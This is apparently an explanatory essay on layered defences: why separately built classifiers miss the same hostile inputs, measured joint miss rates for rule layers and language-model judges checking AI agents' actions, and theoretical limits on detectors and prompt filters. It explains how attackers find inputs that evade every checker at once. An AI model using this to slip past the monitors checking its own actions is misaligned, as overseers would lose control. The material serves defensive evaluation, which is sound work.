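The formula applies only when both classifiers receive the same input, so it doesn't describe a system like MagNet, in which one component alters the image before the next one receives it. Also, r can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. Suppose one classifier misses 10% and another misses 50%, including everything that the better one misses. The weaker classifier then adds nothing under the veto rule, yet r is only 0.33, the highest value possible for those miss rates. For A and B, the lowest possible r is −0.11, which means that they have no misses in common. The correlation should therefore be read together with the joint miss rate.

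### Why separately built classifiers fail together

The same inputs can fool two classifiers even if the teams that built them had no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. This theory comes from research on software reliability, where engineers had proposed having separate teams write programs to the same specification, then running the programs side by side and comparing their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked whether programs written independently would also fail independently.

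Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if someone picks it at random from all the programs that teams might write for the task. For a checker, x is a hostile input, and θ(x) is the chance that a classifier built in a certain way misses it. Now pick two programs independently. On a given x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

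P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step holds because the variance of θ equals the mean of θ² minus (mean of θ)². Multiplying the two failure rates gives (mean of θ)², so it underestimates the joint rate by the variance. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated the result with two similar coins tossed under the same condition. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected of independent coins, although neither coin affects the other.

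The gap is much larger when the hard inputs are rarer and harder. Suppose 10% of hostile inputs are hard, so that a classifier misses them with probability 0.9, and the other 90% are easy, with a miss probability of 0.01. One classifier then misses 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9.9% of hostile inputs. Multiplying the two classifiers' miss rates gives a joint miss rate of about 1%, but the true rate is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 8.1%. The error correlation is about 0.8, even though the two classifiers err independently on any particular input.

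Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain this in *Modelling software design diversity*. When one program fails on an unknown input, that input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In the example above, B misses about 82% of the inputs that A misses.

Adding more classifiers of the same kind reduces misses slowly. In this example, three jointly miss 7.3% and ten still miss 3.5%. A majority vote of three does worse, because at least two of them are wrong on a hard input with probability 0.97. The vote misses 9.7% overall, practically the same as one classifier. If the errors were independent, it would miss 2.7%. Eckhardt and Lee showed that a majority vote can even be less reliable than a single program if there are some inputs on which most programs fail.

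These rates also assume that inputs arrive at random. An attacker who can recognise the hard ones will send only those, and 81% of them pass both classifiers.

The model shows why multiplying two classifiers' miss rates doesn't give their joint miss rate, but it can't be used to calculate the joint rate for a real pair. Estimating θ(x) for even one input would take many independently built classifiers. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that someone has to measure the pair itself.

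### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already begun to test the independence assumption by experiment. The assumption mattered in practice because pairs of separately written programs already controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

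The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas the researchers' test statistic implies there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

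Programs written at different universities still shared errors. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one California program failed on the same 323. If the two had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

Some of the shared mistakes were geometric. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when numerical precision is limited. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or that testing had removed the faults found in only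 one program and left the common ones.

The two researchers answered critics of the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had themselves noted that it covered a single small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. Redundancy still helped in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the programs failed, on average, about a tenth as often as single programs. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some individual programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular system will improve.

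### Using methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programs come from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two development methods differ, so that an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. With a separate function for each method, the joint failure rate is the mean of a product:

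P(both fail) = mean of θ_A · θ_B = (mean of θ_A) · (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the pair then fails together less often than independence predicts.

In the earlier example, the same 10% of hostile inputs were hard for both classifiers. If a different 10% is hard for each, with no overlap, A and B each still miss 9.9%, but the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.19%. This is about a fifth of the 1% found by multiplying their individual miss rates, and far below the 8.1% in the earlier example. An attacker who sends only inputs that are hard for A gets 0.9% of them past both.

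This result was theoretical. Littlewood obtained a similar one for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. A designer can't use either model to find out which methods have opposite weaknesses. Changing the programming language or training set might seem sufficient but still leave the same inputs hard.

### Rules and language-model judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) directly compared two kinds of pair. The comparison involved AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and can, for example, delete a database. A checker examines each action before it runs. Yang used 1,119 written actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 were harmless and 180 called for only a warning. Yang counted misses on the 560 and false alarms on the 379.

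One of the five checkers was a rule layer of 174 text patterns, of the kind a search function uses. The other four were language models acting as judges: an OpenAI model recorded as GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). All five could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" sends the action to a person. The following figures count a review as a catch.

| Pair | Misses alone | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses measured | Equivalent layers |
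|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |

The number of actions that both judges missed was nearly five times what multiplying their individual miss rates predicts, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.43. The number that the rule layer and Opus both missed was very close to the prediction for that pair, although the rule layer was the weakest of the three checkers on its own.

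The last column converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. Yang defines it as

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, for a pair √(p₁p₂). If the errors are independent, P_joint equals g² and n is 2. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06. The scale starts at 1 for complete overlap between equally accurate layers and slightly higher for unequal ones, here 1.06 for the rules and Opus. Classifiers A and B at r = 0.5 would count as 1.26 layers.

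These numbers are uncertain because they are based on only 29 and 7 joint misses. The 95% intervals run from 1.16 to 1.49 for Haiku and Opus, and from 1.72 to 2.48 for the rules and Opus. But the other pairs showed the same pattern. Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges and in none of the four pairs that combined a judge with the rules. When reviews counted as misses, all four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, and adding the rules reduced this to 2.

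One plausible explanation comes from Littlewood and Miller's model. A pattern matches the exact text of a command, whereas a judge interprets what the command would do, so different actions may be hard for each. Yang's data aren't enough to determine the cause. Differences in difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method of calculation.

In these tests, no attacker adapted to the checkers, so an n near 2 measures how they did on a fixed collection of actions. Yang warns against treating that n as protection from an attack aimed at the checkers' joint misses. The correlation can be quite different under attack.

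The collection also favoured the rule layer, whose developers had tuned it on 300 of the actions and added missing rules after seeing some of another 630. On the remaining 189, which covered areas such as cloud services, it missed 46 of the 87 actions it should have blocked. A classifier that blocks at random half the time also makes independent errors, but it lets through half of what its partner misses. On a separate collection from another team, where every checker missed most of the dangerous commands, the errors of pairs that included the rules were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

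Yang also ran a formal test, which could not rule out a meaningful correlation between the rules and the judges. The evidence supports choosing checkers that work differently, but it does not establish that a rule layer and a judge err independently.

### Why accuracy alone did not predict the gain

People usually choose a second checker by testing the candidates separately and taking the most accurate. Yang tested this method by counting, for each possible trio of judges, how many of the trio's misses another checker caught. The totals below add up the results for all four trios, so one action can count several times. Reviews count as misses.

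| Added checker | Misses alone | Trio misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge were almost equally accurate alone, but the rule layer caught four times as many of the trio's misses. The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added nothing to the combination, because all four judges had already caught every cloud action that the new rules caught. The crude list of 50 patterns missed six in seven dangerous actions but caught a few that three language models had missed.

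Accuracy alone is an average over all hostile inputs, but under the veto rule a second checker matters only on the inputs that get past the first. The reduction in the miss rate is

p₁ · P(B catches the input, given that A missed it)

and measuring B separately says nothing about the second factor. Accuracy still matters, as the small contribution of the pattern list shows. A designer needs a checker that is accurate on the particular inputs that the existing one misses.

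How an evaluator counts reviews can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review, so its miss rate is 1.4% if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. When reviews count as catches, the rule layer's advantage over a fourth judge falls from 86 against 22 to 31 against 21, and most of the 31 came from the one trio without GPT-5.5. The right count depends on whether someone reads the escalated cases before the action runs.

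False alarms need the same joint measurement. Haiku raised 18 false alarms on the 379 harmless actions and Opus raised 16, so blocking every action that either one flags would stop between 18 and 34 harmless actions, depending on the overlap. In a smaller comparison on 246 harmless actions, the rule layer and a judge model from DeepSeek each raised 17 false alarms. They shared six, when chance would produce about one. The six were ordinary network and monitoring commands that look like someone probing a system or stealing data. These are few cases, but they show that two checkers that work very differently can still flag the same harmless behaviour.

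### Shared errors across companies

Using a second checker from another company to diversify gained little in Yang's tests. The DeepSeek judge paired with GPT-5.5 came to 1.26 equivalent layers when reviews counted as misses, within the range for pairs of Claude models. DeepSeek paired with the rules came to 1.83.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found shared errors. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They agreed more often when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, and when both were individually accurate. If better models make more similar mistakes, upgrading both checkers could lower each one's miss rate while making the second less useful as a backup. The measure doesn't provide the joint miss rate needed for the formula, and it isn't informative for checkers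 with only two verdicts, because two such checkers always agree when both are wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini made when forecasting the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The result held after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. They conclude that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

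If A and B had an error correlation of 0.77, the average in that study, they would jointly miss 7.9% of hostile inputs. This figure is only an illustration, because forecasting differs from recognising attacks. A surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from an earlier publication. Yang's judges, whose task was much closer to a checker's, had correlations between 0.15 and 0.60 when reviews are counted as catches.

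According to Yang's account of *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. Using a language model to check a closely related one is convenient, but the checker is more likely to accept the mistakes it was added to catch.

### How many tests a low joint miss rate requires

The rarer joint misses are, the more test inputs it takes to measure them. If a pair misses none of n randomly chosen hostile inputs, its true joint miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Confirming the 1% rate predicted for A and B takes around 300 hostile inputs if there are no joint misses, and more if there are some. Of the 300 actions used to tune Yang's rule layer, 129 were dangerous. Every pairing of the rules with a judge caught all 129, but the true joint miss rate could still be as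 high as 2.3%.

Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and that a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. The test inputs must resemble those the system will receive in use, which is hard to arrange when attackers choose what to send.

Changing the system can mean starting the count again. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a repaired program as new unless there are strong grounds for trusting the repair, since a fix can introduce a worse fault. A checker changes whenever its developers retrain it or move its threshold, and a company that rents a model may not know when the model has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but received Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was the model name in the log. Versions can differ a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5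 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run under somewhat different conditions.

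## Why some inputs pass both classifiers

A joint miss rate is measured on a fixed set of inputs, but an attacker can search outside that set and needs only one input that both classifiers misjudge. Mathematical results about single classifiers suggest that such inputs usually exist, often very close to inputs the system handles correctly. These results are also relevant to pairs, because a classifier combined with a checker is itself a classifier.

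### Merging the pair into one classifier

When Carlini and Wagner attacked Gong's detector, they first merged it with the primary model into a single function. Suppose the primary model sorts images into N categories. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be its number for category i before the softmax step, called a logit, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's own logit, which is positive if the detector judges the image to be altered. The merged function G has N + 1 categories, and the last one means "reject":

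G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ, where n = N

Suppose the primary model's largest logit is 8. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the reject category's logit is 1.5 × 8 = 12, which is the largest, so the input is rejected. If the detector's logit is −0.5, the reject category's logit is 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the combined classifier keeps the primary model's label. This works as long as the primary model's largest logit is positive.

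When G returns one of the first N labels, the primary model has chosen that label and the detector has accepted the image. An input that evades both is therefore an ordinary adversarial example for G, and methods for attacking one classifier also work on the pair. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it keeps G's values in a similar range, which their search method requires. Under the veto rule, any number of checkers can be merged in the same way.

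The extra category helps the defender, because the merged classifier succeeds on an altered image if it either labels the image correctly or rejects it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much this helps. Suppose a classifier with a reject option correctly labels an ordinary image x, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of x. Then one can build a classifier without a reject option that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

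The new classifier receives an image at most ε/2 away from x. If the old classifier accepts this image, the new one copies its label. If the old one rejects it, the new one searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the old classifier accepts, and copies that label. The search always succeeds because x itself is in range and the old classifier accepts x. Any image it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the old classifier never accepts an image it has mislabeled.

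So if no classifier can withstand changes of size ε/2 on some task, no combination of classifier and checker can withstand changes of size ε. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 can be used to build a combination that withstands changes of size ε, although this combination may reject some ordinary images.

The search would take far too long to run in practice. Tramèr proposes using the construction to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible, since current evidence suggests that a lack of data, rather than computing power, limits robustness, and the construction needs no extra data. At the time, the best classifier for CIFAR-10 trained without outside data withstood changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value on about 79% of images. A claim that a detector is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier far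 more robust than any known. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a classifier, and later tests broke many of those 12 detectors completely. Defences with mathematically proven robustness fit the prediction much better, and one such detector came within three percentage points of it.

### The shortest way past two linear classifiers

The factor of two limits what a reject option can achieve. How much a particular checker helps depends on how its boundary lies relative to the other classifier's, and this is easiest to calculate when both classifiers are linear.

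Give each classifier a score w · x + b, where w is a list of weights with length 1, and let the classifier block x if the score is positive. Because w has length 1, a positive score is also the distance from x to the boundary. Suppose both classifiers block a hostile input with the same score m, the margin. The attacker wants the shortest change δ that brings both scores down to zero:

w₁ · δ ≤ −m and w₂ · δ ≤ −m

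Adding the two conditions gives (w₁ + w₂) · δ ≤ −2m. The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so δ has a length of at least 2m / ‖w₁ + w₂‖. If c is the cosine of the angle between w₁ and w₂, the length of w₁ + w₂ is √(2 + 2c), and therefore

‖δ‖ ≥ 2m / √(2 + 2c) = m · √(2 / (1 + c))

A change that points directly against w₁ + w₂ has exactly this length, so the attacker can't do better and needn't do worse.

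| Cosine c | Angle between the weights | Shortest change past both | Opening of the region both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | m | 180° |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.15m | 120° |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41m | 90° |
| −0.5 | 120° | 2m | 60° |
| −0.9 | 154° | 4.47m | 26° |
| −0.99 | 172° | 14.1m | 8° |

Adding a second classifier at right angles to the first increases the distance an attacker must move an input by only 41%. The distance rises steeply only when the classifiers point in nearly opposite directions, so that a change that lowers one score raises the other. But this also leaves less room for harmless inputs, which pass only if they fall in the wedge where both scores are negative. The last column shows how that wedge narrows. At c = −1, no change gets past both classifiers, because lowering one score raises the other by the same amount. The two scores then add up to 2m for every input, so at least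 one is always positive and the pair blocks every input.

When the margins are unequal, the second classifier can add no protection. If the margins are 2 and 1 and c is 0.5, the shortest change that crosses the more distant boundary also reaches the nearer one.

The attacker may also start from an ordinary image that the checker already accepts, as in attacks on Gong's and Metzen's detectors. The attacker then has to cross the primary model's boundary without setting off the checker. Moving straight across that boundary changes the checker's score by −mc. This raises the score only if c is negative, so when c is zero or above, the checker makes the attack no harder.

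Adding checks only slowly increases the size of the change needed to evade them all. If k checks are mutually perpendicular and each has margin m, the shortest such change is the sum of k perpendicular steps of length m, so its length is m√k. It takes four checks to double the length needed to evade one, and a hundred to multiply it by ten.

If hostile inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a linear check with a margin of 1.28 on the average hostile input misses 10% of them. Perpendicular checks make independent errors on such data, so only 0.01% of hostile inputs evade all four checks if each has that margin. Going from one check to four therefore cuts the miss rate by a factor of 1,000, but only doubles the distance an attacker has to cover from the average input, to 2.56.

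Neural networks aren't linear, so the formula is only a guide, and only for changes small enough that both scores respond roughly in proportion to the change. For real pairs, c depends largely on whether the two classifiers have learned the same features of the data. Two unrelated random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so classifiers with nothing in common would be close to the right-angled case.

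### Rare errors are close to most inputs

With curved boundaries, it might seem possible to keep the joint errors in some remote corner. For one kind of data, geometry rules this out. Suppose an input consists of many numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use a known theorem about such data, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of inputs has probability u, then the inputs within distance η of that set have a probability of at least

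Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Let the set be all inputs the pair jointly gets wrong. When η = Φ⁻¹(1 − u), the two terms in the brackets cancel, leaving Φ(0), which is one half. So at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of Φ⁻¹(1 − u) from a joint error.

A small colour photograph like those in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers. A typical input of that size from this distribution has a length of about √3,072, or 55.

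| Joint error rate u | Half of all inputs are at most this far from a joint error | Share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (A alone) | 1.28 | 2.3% |
| 5.5% (A and B, error correlation 0.5) | 1.60 | 2.9% |
| 1% (A and B, independent errors) | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 6.7% |

Cutting the joint error rate from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement by the previous section's measure, raises the limit from 2.33 to 3.72. The limit depends only on the total probability of joint errors, not on how many classifiers the system contains or what they read.

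The distances are small because the data vary by only about 1 along any single direction, however many dimensions there are, whereas the length of the whole input grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. A step of 2 or 3 in a well-chosen direction therefore crosses most of the distribution but barely changes the input as a whole. The table gives the distances for the best case, in which all the errors lie on one side of a flat boundary. Any other arrangement with the same total probability puts at least as many inputs within a given distance of an error.

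### Twenty million tests without an error

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the effect on a task simple enough that they could calculate the right answer for any input. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify which sphere a point was on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors when they tested it on another 20 million.

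They then searched for mistakes deliberately by moving a point in small steps that raised the network's error and kept the point on its sphere. They found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, no two were closer together than 1.25.

Because the search never left the sphere, each error it found was a legitimate data point. MagNet's assumption about where adversarial examples lie would fail on this task. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that nothing about a point here could reveal that someone had tampered with it.

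They also proved a version of the distance limit for spheres. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − u) / √n. By the approximation they plot, an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions allows an average distance of about 0.10, and doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 2 in a million. They trained 60 networks of three designs, from one with a single hidden layer to one with eight layers and 29 million parameters. For all three, the measured distances were close to the largest that the error rates allowed. A checker with a very different architecture would have faced the same trade-off on this task, though the experiment doesn't show whether two networks would err at the same points.

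The simplest of the three designs shows how a network can be so accurate and still make errors close to points it classifies correctly. Its decision depends on 500 coefficients, and the network is perfect only if each one lies in a known range. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. The estimated error rate was still around 1 in 10²⁰, because the deviations cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker can pick a direction in which they don't cancel.

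### Whether real data behave this way

The distance limit applies only while some errors remain, so it doesn't prove that robustness is impossible. With unlimited training data, the same simple network reached the perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a robust classifier for the concentric spheres.

The stronger objection is that the early papers on such limits offered no experiments to show that their assumptions hold for real images, according to *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020). Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that errors on handwritten digits could in principle lie about five times as far away as they do. They constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, whereas an actual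 network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The larger distance is possible because digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Geometry alone therefore doesn't explain why real networks are so easy to fool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the geometric result as a warning and probably only part of the explanation.

The inequality can be applied to real images without assuming anything about how they are distributed. The method is to add random noise to one photograph many times, so that the noisy copies follow a bell curve by construction. If the noise has standard deviation s per pixel value and the two classifiers fail together on 1% of the copies, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33s of a joint error, while the noise itself has a length of about 55s. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*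 (2020) attributes an argument of this kind to later work by Gilmer and others, who regard adversarial examples as a natural consequence of errors on noisy images. The argument applies only if the pair sometimes fails together on noisy copies, and a designer can measure how often it does.

Fawzi and colleagues modeled realistic images as the output of a smooth function that turns a list of d numbers drawn from a bell curve into an image, as image-generating networks do. "Smooth" means that a change of length r in the list changes the image by at most L · r, for some constant L. If no category covers more than half the data, then for any classifier, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image with a different label. When d is large and L is small, 2L is a small fraction of a typical image's length.

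They extended the proof to two classifiers. If the two disagree on at most a share δ of images, then a single change no longer than η alters both labels for at least this share of images:

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²) − 2δ

For classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, and changes of length 2L, this comes to 73%. Greater accuracy doesn't protect the pair, because accurate classifiers rarely disagree, which makes δ small. The theorem applies to two classifiers that label the same categories, and its simple form needs at least three categories. It doesn't cover a primary model paired with a tamper detector, which has to be analyzed using the joint error set.

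In their experiments, the bound was far from tight. They calculated that for a quarter of CIFAR-10 images, some change no longer than 10% of the image's length must fool the classifier. The changes they actually found were about 0.02% of that length for two undefended networks and 0.2% for a network trained to resist attacks. Even the most resistant network was therefore fooled by changes 50 times smaller than the bound.

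The bound also holds for every classifier, including human vision. If small changes to an image can't fool people, then the theorem's main assumption, that a smooth function of many independent numbers can describe natural images, is false. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and suggest that realistic models of images may need fewer dimensions or sudden jumps between categories.

### Inputs that no efficient checker can recognise

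Geometric limits of this kind don't carry over to language models, because an attacker can rewrite a request completely, and the distance between the two versions then means little. Other theorems address how much computation it takes to tell a hostile input from a harmless one, without relying on distance.

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every task a classifier can learn allows at least one of these:

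| What exists | What it does |
|---|---|
| Adversarial defence | A classifier with an alarm stays silent on ordinary data, and either answers an attacker's inputs with few errors or raises the alarm |
| Transferable attack | An attacker produces inputs that look like ordinary data to every defender with the same resources, and that all these defenders get wrong |
| Watermark | The maker of a model knows hidden test inputs that the model's users, if they have far less computing power, will get wrong without noticing |

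The defence pairs a primary model with a checker, so the theorem is directly relevant to when such a pair can work. If a transferable attack exists instead, no checker within the resource limit can help. A watermark lets a maker prove that someone has copied a model, but the watermark also works like a planted weakness, which matters to a company running a model that someone else trained.

The theorem measures resources by circuit size, roughly the number of elementary operations. If learning the task takes a circuit of size S, the defence may use resources on the order of S, and the theorem guarantees its success only against attackers who use less than about √S. From this, Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that a defender needs about T² operations to withstand an attacker who uses T, so an attacker who uses a million operations would require a defender to use about a trillion.

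If a task has a bounded VC dimension, defences exist even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination. This guarantee may mean little for modern neural networks, which belong to such flexible families that standard results based on VC dimension explain little about their performance.

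The researchers constructed a task with a transferable attack, using a form of encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it. They also showed that any task with a transferable attack must contain two kinds of data that are very different statistically but that no efficient program can tell apart. Such pairs are close to the basic ingredients of cryptography. It is not known whether judging photographs or requests is a task of this kind.

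### Filters that are faster than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) applied cryptography to checkers for language models. They considered a prompt filter that runs much faster than the primary model and has no access to that model's internal state. Most guard models and first-stage classifiers fit this description at least roughly, since a checker as large as the primary model would double the computation.

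According to the theorem, some language models give harmful answers to certain hostile prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The theorem requires harmless prompts to be varied enough, and it depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on them. Cryptographers have proposed several ways to construct these puzzles but can't prove them secure without further assumptions.

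The conclusion is stronger for output filters in one way, because even a filter that runs longer than the primary model can fail, as long as it is efficient in the computer science sense. But the theorem assumes that neither the filter nor the model can consult the true measure of harm. It doesn't apply when harmful answers are easy to recognize, as with many requests for dangerous instructions. It concerns answers whose harm appears only in their consequences, such as a complicated business plan that excludes certain customers without saying so.

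Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. They proved that there are models no fast filter can protect, but not that any model in use is one of them. They argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, and cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum network that took more than $60 million. That precedent is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is weak evidence of how likely such a model is to be in use.

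The proof assumes that the filter is faster than the model and works from outside it. A linear probe is much faster, but it reads activations that the primary model has already used its full computation to produce, so the theorem doesn't cover it. This fits the paper's conclusion that filters outside the model can't ensure safety on their own, but it doesn't prove that probes are secure.

### What it costs to find such an input

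Most of these theorems prove that an input or a model exists, but an attacker still has to find the input. For example, the Gaussian argument shows that most inputs have a joint error nearby, but it doesn't give the direction to that error in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error of a neural network is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

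However, an attacker doesn't need the nearest error. On the spheres, random testing found no errors in 20 million tries, but a search of at most 1,000 steps from a given point found one because it could follow the network's gradient. The same search found no errors in networks trained on spheres of fewer than 100 dimensions, though the researchers point out that it may have missed some.

The distinction also applies to defenders. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a language model can produce every possible text, a program that blocks exactly the forbidden texts exists only if some procedure can decide for every text whether it is forbidden. Some rules have no such procedure, such as a ban on every program that would eventually perform a harmful action. But if the model's answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many forbidden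 texts, so a perfect checker exists for any rule. It could simply be a list of all the forbidden texts, though it may be that nobody can write that list.

Their proof that errors are unavoidable also puts no lower limit on how often they happen. For any fixed pattern of use, there is a checker that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks as small a share of the permitted texts as one likes. An attacker doesn't follow a fixed pattern of use. Amer and colleagues therefore calculate the expected loss separately. If a share α of all uses come from attackers, an attacker succeeds with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least

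α · σ · λ

The average error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose 1 use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and each successful attack does $1 million of damage. If half of the attackers find an input that passes both classifiers, the expected loss is at least $50 per use. If the search is so slow that only 1 in 100 attackers succeeds before giving up, the minimum falls to $1, even if just as many such inputs exist.

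## Measuring how often an input that fools one classifier fools the other

An attacker facing two classifiers can avoid searching against both if inputs made to fool one of them usually fool the other as well. Researchers call the share that do so the transfer rate. For inputs made against classifier A, it is

T(A→B) = (inputs that fool both A and B) / (inputs that fool A)

On a fixed collection of hostile inputs, the share of classifier A's misses that classifier B also misses is the rate at which both miss divided by A's miss rate. In Yang's collection of agent actions, Opus missed 29 of the 59 dangerous actions that Haiku missed (49%), but 7 of the 75 that the rule layer missed (9%).

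The transfer rate adds new information when an attacker makes inputs to fool a particular classifier. Inputs made to fool A and inputs made to fool B are then two different sets, so the transfer rate from A to B can differ greatly from the rate from B to A.

### How to build a transfer matrix

An evaluator attacks each system separately, keeps the inputs that succeed, and runs them on every other system. The results form a table with a row for each system attacked and a column for each system tested. The primary model without a checker needs a row and a column too. Suppose A and B are checkers around the same primary model, and an evaluator finds these invented rates:

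| Inputs made against | Primary model alone | Primary model with A | Primary model with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Primary model with A | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Primary model with B | 100% | 30% | 100% |

In the second row, B stops 40% of the inputs that get past A, because in this example the changes that get an input past A often get it past B too. This is lower than the 90% someone might expect from the top row alone, where A and B each miss 10% of a static attack.

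The first column gives the percentage of inputs that still fool the primary model. It is 100% here because neither checker alters the primary model's input. MagNet does alter it, so an image that evades MagNet may not fool the primary model on its own, and the percentage could be lower.

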